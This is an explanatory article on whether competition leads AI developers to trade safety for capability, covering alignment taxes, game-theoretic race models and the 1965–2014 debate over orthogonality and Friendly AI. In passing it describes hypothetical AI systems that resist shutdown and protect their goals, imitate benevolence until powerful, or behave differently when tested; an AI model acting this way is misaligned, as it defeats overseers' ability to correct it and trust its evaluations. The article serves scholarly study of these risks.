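# AI Capability versus Safe Design under Competition

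## Capability, safe design and what a race is

Capability versus safe design under competition is a problem in AI governance, the study of how societies steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI developer has to make a system that is good at its tasks and safe for both its users and people who never chose to use it. Work on capability and work on safety need the same researchers, computers and time, so a developer can sometimes improve capability faster by doing less for safety. A developer that fears being beaten by a rival has an extra reason to do so.

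People who worry about AI competition often say that companies are racing, so they will build powerful AI without safe values. This statement contains three claims, and evidence for one does not prove the others.

### The terms

Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks, whatever goals it serves. A system that writes good code is capable whether the code is used to run a hospital's computers or to attack them. A system's capability also varies from task to task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, calls capability "jagged" because a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

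Safe design means giving a system values and behaviour that are safe for its developers and others, and it includes testing and safeguards. "Values" here means whatever determines which outcomes the system works towards, and does not imply that the system has feelings. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a responsible developer's tasks include testing a system during development, judging its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it if it falls short. Delaying or abandoning a system may cost a developer far more than a safety team's salaries.

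Alignment is the part of safe design that concerns a system's goals rather than who may use it. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on other people, while a socially aligned system takes account of everyone it affects. A trading program that enriches its owner by wrecking a market is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The distinction matters for competition because customers will pay for a system that does what they ask, but it is not obvious who would pay for social alignment.

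*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies an even narrower usage among some researchers, in which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. Aligning a system then just means making it better at tasks, and a capable but unaligned system is nearly a contradiction in terms. The dispute about capability and safe values is instead about whether a system that performs its tasks well also has aims that people can accept.

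An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, the expense of the alignment work, and the delay before release. It suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. If the safer system must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its less safe counterpart, it needs twice the computing for every task, which is a tax of 100 per cent. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system destroys all its performance. The performance tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises a system's test scores.

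An externality is a cost of someone's action that falls on others, so the person acting leaves it out of the decision. Faulty brakes endanger drivers, who can buy another make next time, but also pedestrians, who aren't the manufacturer's customers. Liability law makes the manufacturer pay for some of that harm. But as Askell and colleagues note, a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

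A race is a contest in which arriving first, or staying ahead, brings a large part of the reward. Much ordinary competition isn't like this. Two bakeries may compete on the same street for decades, and neither gains much from having opened a week earlier. AI development might not be a race either. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. They add that an AI race may have no finish line, in which case developers would compete only to stay ahead. Where speed does bring a large advantage, the danger is a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers its precautions because the others do or might.

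### Three claims

Separability is the technological claim that a system can be made highly capable without being given safe values. The best-known related idea in philosophy is the orthogonality thesis, the view that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any goal. Neglect is a claim about conduct, that developers do less safe design than they should. The claim about competition is the causal claim that rivalry makes this neglect worse.

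Separability can hold without developers neglecting safe design. An electrician can wire a house without fuses and the lights will work, yet electricians fit fuses. Askell and colleagues list the usual reasons companies take such care: buyers prefer safe products, courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and the people who run and staff companies mind whether they hurt anyone. A low alignment tax also helps, because developers then gain little by skipping the work. However, the worrying kind of neglect requires at least some separability. If separability were false, a developer who neglected safe values would build a system that did not work well, and would largely bear the consequences.

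A developer with no rivals can also neglect safety. It may misjudge the danger, or judge it correctly and let most of it fall on other people. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* adds a commercial motive. A weaker system is worth less to customers, and each day of delay loses revenue from those who would have paid for the unaligned version. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, presents an economic model in which a single provider sells access to an AI system to several firms, which build products on it and bear the cost when it misbehaves. The provider may still invest less in safety than would be best for the industry's combined profit, because it has to bargain over fees and so captures only part of the value its safety work creates.

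In the same model, the downstream firms sell similar products and compete on safety. A firm that makes its own copy of the system safer has fewer accidents and lower costs as a result, so it takes sales from the others. Each firm therefore has a stronger motive to invest in safety than it would if the firms planned together, and in general they spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit. For two firms whose products are halfway to being perfect substitutes, Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm's own profit is a third more sensitive to that firm's costs than industry profit is.

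Tsoy's result shows that rivalry need not erode safety in a market where the firm that causes an accident pays for it. But the result is narrow. It compares competing firms with firms that coordinate, and Tsoy finds separately that adding more firms to the market reduces what each one spends on safety, because lower profits leave it less to protect. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only everyday errors of the sort that more training data reduces. No firm in the model gains by being first, as firms in a race do.

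### Two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, are developing similar systems, and each must choose between careful and hasty development without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is overall for each lab, with A's number first.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. A therefore gains one point by being hasty, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both labs end up hasty with 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had been careful.

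Mutual haste is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A lab that became careful by itself would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because a lab that became hasty by itself would rise from 3 to 4. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) names the four payoffs, from highest to lowest, temptation (here 4), reward (3), punishment (2) and sucker (1). It defines the game by this order, so raising the 4 to 40 would not change the labs' choices.

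Trust does not rescue them. Askell and colleagues write the choice as a comparison of expected values. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. Then

- care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A;
- haste is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* to A.

The gap is one point whatever the value of *p*, so a lab would gain by rushing even if it were certain its rival would be careful.

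Suppose a lab that rushes alone shares in the disaster it risks, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 while the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2.5), but still does better by being hasty if B is hasty (2 against 1). Mutual care has become a Nash equilibrium, and mutual haste remains one. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

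In an assurance game, enough trust in its rival can make care a lab's better choice, which it could not do before. Haste is now worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*, and care is still worth 1 + 2*p*, so care is better when *p* is above two thirds. That is a demanding level, because a lab that knew nothing about its rival and put the odds at even would expect 2.25 from haste and 2 from care, and would rush. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hunting hare, the equivalent of haste, is generally the safer bet when the temptation and punishment payoffs add up to more than the reward and sucker payoffs, and here the sums are 4.5 and 4.

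Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine for rushing. Labs in an assurance game may need only good evidence of what the other is doing, which inspections or open records could supply. Changing the payoffs also helps in the assurance game. If a lab that was careful alone received 2.1 instead of 1, each lab would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, so neither would need to trust the other.

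*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, finds that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. The two-lab example shows how this can happen. Suppose that haste by either lab in the first table brings the same risk of disaster, which lowers each lab's payoff by 1.5 on average. Against a careful rival, A gets 3 for care and 2.5 for haste, as in the assurance game. Against a hasty rival, A gets −0.5 for care and 0.5 for haste, the same one-point gap as without the disaster. The gap would still be one point if the disaster were ten times worse. A lab that is sure its rival will rush cannot prevent the disaster by holding back, so the prospect of disaster restrains only a lab that thinks its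 rival might hold back too.

Researchers disagree about which game AI development resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios drawn from game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to advocates of racing and rejects it, arguing that they overrate the prize and that racing raises the risks and provokes opponents to race too. A two-by-two table cannot settle this disagreement. Among other things, it leaves out degrees of caution, which were central to the first formal race model, from 2013. The table also counts only what the labs care about. Two labs could both be careful by their own standards and still expose outsiders to more danger than those outsiders would accept.

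### What would count as evidence

The most direct test of whether capability and safe design are separable is to train two versions of a system from the same starting point, one with safety training and one without, and compare their performance and behaviour. If the version without safety training is just as capable but behaves worse, the two are separable. People sometimes think a finding that safety training doesn't reduce performance refutes this, but it doesn't, because a developer might still be able to skip safety training and have a capable system. Behaviour is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safe values than it appears.

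Judging whether a developer has neglected safety requires a standard for how much care is enough. A safety budget shows little by itself. Askell and colleagues propose that a developer has acted responsibly if most people would find the risks tolerable and would also accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. Records of how long a developer tested a system, which faults it knew of at release, and whether it kept its own published commitments all help in judging whether it met that standard. Years without an accident are weaker evidence, at least about disasters that would be rare even under careless management.

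The claim about competition is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing developers who face different levels of rivalry but are otherwise alike. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, made such a comparison in structural biology, where scientists race to publish the shapes of proteins and a public database scores the quality of each result. They estimated each protein's scientific promise from facts available before the work began. Compared with structures near the bottom of that scale, those near the top were more likely to attract several teams at once, took over two months less to finish, and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

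Promising proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who cared less about being first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more competition worked faster and ran fewer quality checks. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of billions of dollars, but later work could not undo an irreversible AI accident.

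By contrast, Gaynor, surveying research on hospital markets, reports that most studies of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, found higher quality where hospitals faced more competition, while results for privately insured patients were mixed. Theory predicts this pattern, because hospitals have to attract patients by quality when regulators fix prices above cost. When hospitals also set their own prices, competition could raise or lower quality. Evidence about what AI developers' customers reward, and whether they can judge safety, is therefore as relevant to the claim about competition as evidence about speed. Askell and colleagues expected most customers to know little about the harm a system might do.

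## Early arguments that capability and safe values can come apart, 1965 to 2014

The argument that machines could be capable without having safe values predates any system on which it could be tested. It began as a proviso in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper by the British statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

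Nothing earlier in Good's argument guarantees that the machine would be docile. His definition covers only skill at intellectual work, so a machine could meet it while ignoring everyone's instructions. Good expected people to teach the machine much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement, but he was discussing how it would learn language and meaning, and he did not explain how it would become docile. He also left open whether the machine would benefit the world. He cited a calculation that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

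Good still thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he later changed his mind. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Friendly AI as a separate problem

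In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) treated Good's proviso as an engineering problem. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and do not harm them, and he divided the work of building one into three tasks: getting a particular decision right (Friendship content), building an AI that can learn what Friendliness is (Friendship acquisition), and building an AI whose goals include learning it (Friendship structure).

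This division narrows the claim that capability and safe values are separable. Yudkowsky thought that acquisition was probably the hardest of the three parts, but that developers would have to solve it anyway, because an AI that could not learn difficult concepts would not be intelligent enough to need Friendliness. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. On this view, a highly capable system will be able to work out what people value, but it may have no reason to act on that knowledge.

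Yudkowsky (2006) extended the argument in a draft book chapter, published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The chapter describes a "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", in which someone reasons that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake city-sized ones. The missing premise is that the superintelligence would want to bake them. Pessimists make this mistake when they argue that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could, as do optimists who argue the same about curing diseases.

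Yudkowsky called the division between capability and motive useful but anthropomorphic, and did not think the two were literally separate parts of a mind. He preferred to speak of an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards a small set of outcomes. An observer may be able to predict the outcome without predicting the steps, as a passenger who does not know the city can predict that the car will reach the airport but not which turns the driver will take. On this view, the developer's problem is to choose which outcomes a powerful process steers towards.

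The chapter distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders have chosen the wrong aim, so even success would not help anyone. Programmers who wrote their favourite political system into an AI, sincerely but wrongly believing it would make people happy, would be committing a philosophical failure.

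Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then rewarding more intelligent machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to tell smiles from frowns might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the system was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work. A superintelligent version might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. But Hibbard also wrote that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, so the two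 men agreed that motives and means are separable but disagreed about how hard it was to get the motives right.

### Harmless goals and dangerous behaviour

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect that a system without safe values would be dangerous rather than merely odd or useless. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot cannot win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computers would let it examine more moves, so it has a reason to acquire them. It would win fewer games if someone gave it a different goal, so it also has a reason to protect its current one. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

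Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that indifference to people would be enough to make an AI dangerous, because human survival requires energy and other scarce resources for which the AI may have other uses. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because its developers would otherwise shut it down and it could no longer pursue its goals. Both arguments apply to systems that plan ahead and can recognise a shutdown as an obstacle, which a pocket calculator cannot do, however fast it is.

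In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can in principle vary almost independently. Final goals are those a system pursues for their own sake, and by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system that wanted above all to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

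Bostrom paired this with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which generalises Omohundro's drives. Many different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This implies that observers can predict some of a system's behaviour, including behaviour that could bring it into conflict with people, even though the orthogonality thesis implies that they cannot infer its final goal from its intelligence.

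### Why developers might leave values out

None of these arguments implies that developers will neglect a machine's values. Most people who can build a powerful machine would prefer that it not kill them. The early authors therefore had to explain why capable developers might still fail to give it safe values, and most of them described mistakes rather than bad intentions.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, they could make it ultraintelligent for perhaps twice the cost. He took Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people could overlook this possibility. People who don't expect machines to become cleverer than humans have little reason to plan how to control such machines.

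Yudkowsky thought the main danger was mistakenly believing that an AI would be friendly. He compared this to early researchers who expected simple neural networks to be intelligent but could not explain why. A developer could be just as vague about why an AI would be friendly and, unlike those researchers, succeed in building something intelligent. He wrote that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI was not deadly in itself, if developers knew that they did not know. He also described developers who underestimate the machine's power and so do not care enough about what it will do.

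Other explanations concern what the field rewarded. AI researchers had publicly made large promises and broken them, and by 2006 it was already daring to talk about human-level AI. Yudkowsky observed that working on making a superhuman AI friendly was two steps more daring. Some researchers accepted that the problem mattered but thought it was too early to work on it. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously, but replied that it takes about ten years to become outstanding in any field, so people would have to start long before anyone urgently needed them. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* applies the criticism to Yudkowsky himself. He had intended to build an AI before he knew how to make it safe, and he found it very hard to say "I don't know how to do this yet" in a field where people were interested in code.

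Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, said in an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. This evidence is thin because Tallinn and Yudkowsky were both describing private conversations, and both wanted more support for work on the problem. It also dates from before large companies had AI safety teams, and ignorance is a much less plausible explanation today.

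In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that a programmer who mainly wants to get a system working as quickly as possible would tend to give it a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. Such a goal is easier to program, and easier for a machine to learn, than anything resembling human values. Of the authors in this section, Bostrom came closest to saying that the pursuit of capability itself leads developers to neglect values. His argument applies even to a developer with no rivals.

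Some of these texts mention rivals, usually briefly. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recalled discussing the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) listed "first-mover incentives" among the factors that could speed up AI. They argued that governments and companies that thought AI was within reach would expect great advantages from building it first, and might start an arms race. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited work by Carl Shulman on a race that might be won by the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed. These passages describe a motive for haste, but not how strong it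 is or when a developer would resist it.

### Does intelligence bring good values?

The oldest objection to the idea that capability and safe values are separable is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and do it. Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements bind every rational being because it is rational. If so, a machine that reasoned better than people might also behave better, and a developer who worked only on capability would get good values as a by-product. David Hume, by contrast, held that an agent can use reason to work out how to get what it wants, but that reason does not settle what it should want.

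Chalmers wrote that, on a Humean view, an AI system of any intelligence could have any values, so its designers would have to take care over them. On a Kantian view, some values are more rational than others. But greater intelligence would bring good values only if it brought greater rationality of the relevant kind, and if that kind of rationality favoured moral values. A Kantian could accept that such rationality favours moral values and still doubt that a machine excellent at engineering and persuasion is rational in Kant's sense. Even a perfectly moral machine might not put human interests first, because it might conclude, for example, that other machines mattered more.

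Goertzel's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* reports an empirical version of the objection, Mark Waser's (2008) argument that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. Waser drew on evolution and human history, and argued that cooperation makes better economic sense than the alternative. But the historical evidence comes mostly from dealings between parties who could help or hurt each other, so even selfish parties had reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky had already advised designers not to rely on such incentives, since an AI with much greater physical power than everyone else might have nothing to gain from a bargain.

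Bostrom tried to make the orthogonality thesis independent of the dispute between Hume and Kant. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine might be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty needed to grasp those truths or be moved by them. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, so such a machine would still count as highly intelligent.

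In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that this defence creates a problem for the standard argument that AI may cause human extinction. They reconstructed that argument from two premises: that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In their view, the first premise needs general intelligence, the kind that lets people outdo other animals across the board, and this includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, which takes the goals as given. They concluded that the argument is invalid if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, and that at least one premise is false if it means the same thing in both.

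A defender of Bostrom can reply that reflection has to start from existing values. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would understand the offer and refuse, because he would judge the pill by his current values. A machine that reflected on its goal of calculating pi might likewise judge every alternative goal by how many digits it would produce. Whether all reflection works this way is close to the original disagreement between Hume and Kant, so the reply will not persuade a convinced Kantian.

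The criticism weakens the extinction argument more than the claim that capability and safe values are separable. A company can neglect safe values and cause serious harm with a system that never reflects on its goals and never becomes superintelligent. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage. Similarly, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) has questioned Good's explosion, doubting that self-improving machines would keep improving at an accelerating rate, but a system whose capability grew slowly could still have the wrong aims.

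### Would a capable machine misread its makers?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued on engineering grounds against the claim that capability and safe values are separable. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) considers stories in which people tell a superintelligent machine to make everyone happy and it puts them all on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. The people scream that this is not what they meant. The machine understands their protests, and everything else about human psychology, but carries on because its code defines happiness in a way that the drip satisfies.

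Loosemore argued that this machine is incoherent. An intelligent system has to know that its reasoning can go wrong, because it works with incomplete evidence and imperfect concepts. If its plan to make people happy contradicts nearly everything it knows about happiness, it should treat the contradiction as a sign of error. The machine in the stories instead treats its own conclusions as infallible. That flaw would also lead it to equally absurd mistakes about physics, money and its enemies' intentions, so it would never become capable enough to threaten anyone.

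Loosemore proposed an alternative design in which thousands of weak constraints jointly determine each concept and each decision, so that no single faulty definition can override the rest. If he was right, any highly capable system would also interpret instructions sensibly, and a developer who neglected sensible interpretation would have a poor product.

The usual reply distinguishes understanding a wish from caring about it. Rob Bensinger made it in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A superintelligent machine could certainly work out what its makers had meant. But if its goal is to maximise a quantity that they specified badly, knowing that they meant something else would not change that goal. A person can know that evolution "designed" the enjoyment of sex to produce children, and still use contraception. Yudkowsky had given a version of this reply in 2006, arguing that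 the code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to inspect the code and send it back if it is mistaken. Programmers could try to write a system that cares about what they really meant, but they would have to do so deliberately, and could get it wrong too.

Bensinger added a timing problem. Programmers must give a machine its first goal before it is capable enough to explain human values to them. Once it is that capable, it may resist their attempts to correct that goal.

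Loosemore and his critics were partly talking about different kinds of system. His argument is strong for a system that applies one literal formula to a messy world, because such a system would also fail at ordinary tasks and its developers would notice. It is weaker for a system that interprets language well but has learned an aim its developers didn't intend. That system makes no reasoning error when it acts against their wishes, so it has no contradiction to detect. Which kind developers build is an empirical question, and in 2014 nobody had a general-purpose system to test.

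A machine that fully succeeded on Loosemore's terms would always do what its maker meant. It would be directly aligned but not necessarily socially aligned, so it would protect outsiders only as far as its maker cared about them.

### Would anyone buy it?

A third objection relies on customers rather than on the machine's reasoning. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* suggested that market forces might achieve much of what Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted from safety research. "People simply won't buy unsafe machines", the reader wrote, with a possible exception for the military. Customers would return a household robot that ignored its owner, so developers who wanted sales would have to work on obedience, and the most capable products would also be the best behaved.

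The same reader gave a reason for doubt. Car makers know how to make cars safer, but large numbers of people still die on the roads because societies accept those deaths in exchange for speed. Buyers reward safety only until they want something else more. They also have to see a danger before they can reward a product for avoiding it. The smiley-face machine would please its customers until they could no longer return it, and so would an AI that imitated benevolence.

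How much customers can correct faults in AI depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress would come from many innovations spread across many firms, so no single project would leap far ahead of the rest of the world. In that case, faults would show up in weak systems first, and buyers, courts and regulators could respond before stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected that one system might improve itself so quickly that people could have no chance to respond after the first serious fault. The market objection is much stronger if Hanson is right, though even then the market protects customers better than third parties.

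### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, so a forecast also requires a claim about what developers will probably build. Critics noticed this gap early. Goertzel accepted that advanced AI carried risks, but complained in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had not seen a clear logical argument for the institute's view and had to construct one himself. In a reply to Yudkowsky published by Econlib (2016), an economist agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but did not accept that this makes them likely to be dangerous.

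Suppose, using invented numbers, that 990 of every 1,000 possible designs for a highly capable system have aims that people could not accept. Developers who chose a design at random would have a 99 per cent chance of picking one of these. But developers train systems on human examples, test them and discard the ones that behave badly, which might reduce the risk to 5 per cent. The orthogonality thesis would be equally true in both cases.

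Testing reduces the danger only if systems with unacceptable aims fail the tests. Suppose that half of the systems a developer trains have acceptable aims and that all of these pass. If one in ten of the others also passes, about 9 per cent of the systems that reach customers have unacceptable aims. If eight in ten of the others pass, because they behave well when observed, the figure is 44 per cent. The argument about imitated benevolence therefore matters, since the reliability of testing largely determines how dangerous the separability of capability and safe values is in practice. Later experiments on trained models provide evidence about this that early writers lacked.

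The number of developers also matters, even if they ignore one another. Yudkowsky compared a series of independently built superintelligences to turning over cards from a deck, in which the ace of spades eventually appears. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving its system unacceptable aims, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. This calculation gives a reason to worry about having many developers, but it doesn't show that competition makes any of them less careful, because it holds each developer's chance at 5 per cent.

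### Safety before capability

Muehlhauser and Salamon drew on the early arguments to recommend "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it. For AI, they wanted progress on safety to outpace progress on capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. The recommendation makes sense only if safety and capability are at least partly separable, because nobody could put one ahead of the other if every advance in capability automatically brought an equal advance in safety.

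Yudkowsky thought faster computers let developers build intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but he saw no obvious reason why they would help make it Friendly. He wrote that it was acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI, an outcome that cheaper computing made easier to reach.

Slowing capability, unlike speeding up safety work, requires a developer to get the agreement of others. The reader who raised the market objection to Muehlhauser's draft also pointed out that a group that gave up risky research on its own might only hand the lead to someone else, and that a worldwide agreement might be unachievable. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise thought the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.

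*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay on the Singularity Institute's strategy, argued that developers who did not require their system to be friendly would probably finish before anyone who, like the institute, insisted on a proof that it was. The essay therefore recommended that the institute also share its theoretical insights with people building AI by less rigorous methods, to help them with their own safety mechanisms.

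## The first race model, 2009 to 2016

Carl Shulman's 2009 conference paper *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, which Yudkowsky and colleagues cited in 2010, was about regulation. Some authors had called on governments to slow research on advanced AI, to leave time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rule, and some pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's paper discussed how AI differs from the nuclear case.

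Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the paper for the danger that the least cautious competitor might win. Rivalry can make developers less careful, but this danger exists even if it doesn't. If nine developers are cautious and the tenth is reckless, the tenth may finish first because it skips steps, and everyone else then has to live with its system.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why states might run such a race. A small lead in most weapons does not let one power disarm another, because a state with slightly older weapons can still deter an attack. But if advanced AI greatly sped up research, a lead of a few months could leave rivals many generations of technology behind. The first five nuclear powers first tested nuclear bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of months or years between competitors would not be unusual.

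Shulman and Armstrong also noted that an accident with advanced AI would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner. As an example of how safety could mean going slower, they noted that more computing power lets AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but people can then no longer supervise them in detail. The powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

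History offers little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a substantial risk of global catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere alight. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis confirmed it only after the tests. As Shulman and Armstrong observed, nobody had to choose between the advantage and such a risk.

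In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the same problem for any group of projects close to building advanced AI. If the first to finish gains a great deal, each project may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He suggested treating a project's performance as its capability minus a penalty for its precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that if precautions were only a penalty, nobody would take any, even without rivals. The winner has to live with its own AI, so it benefits from having been careful. Competition should therefore usually reduce safety below the level people would want, but not always to zero.

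### How the model works

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this reasoning into a formal model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

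The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

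The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, teams usually differ in capability by several points, so dropping every precaution rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because haste would gain it nothing, so all the danger comes from competition. Armstrong and colleagues assumed separability, meaning that a team can build its AI at any level of safety, and they left out other reasons a team might neglect safety, such as ignorance of the danger. Their abstract says each team takes the "correct" amount of precaution, but this means only that the teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium.

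### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013. AI groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard advanced AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

All teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

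- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/μ.
- If the team would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work. This costs it ε/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

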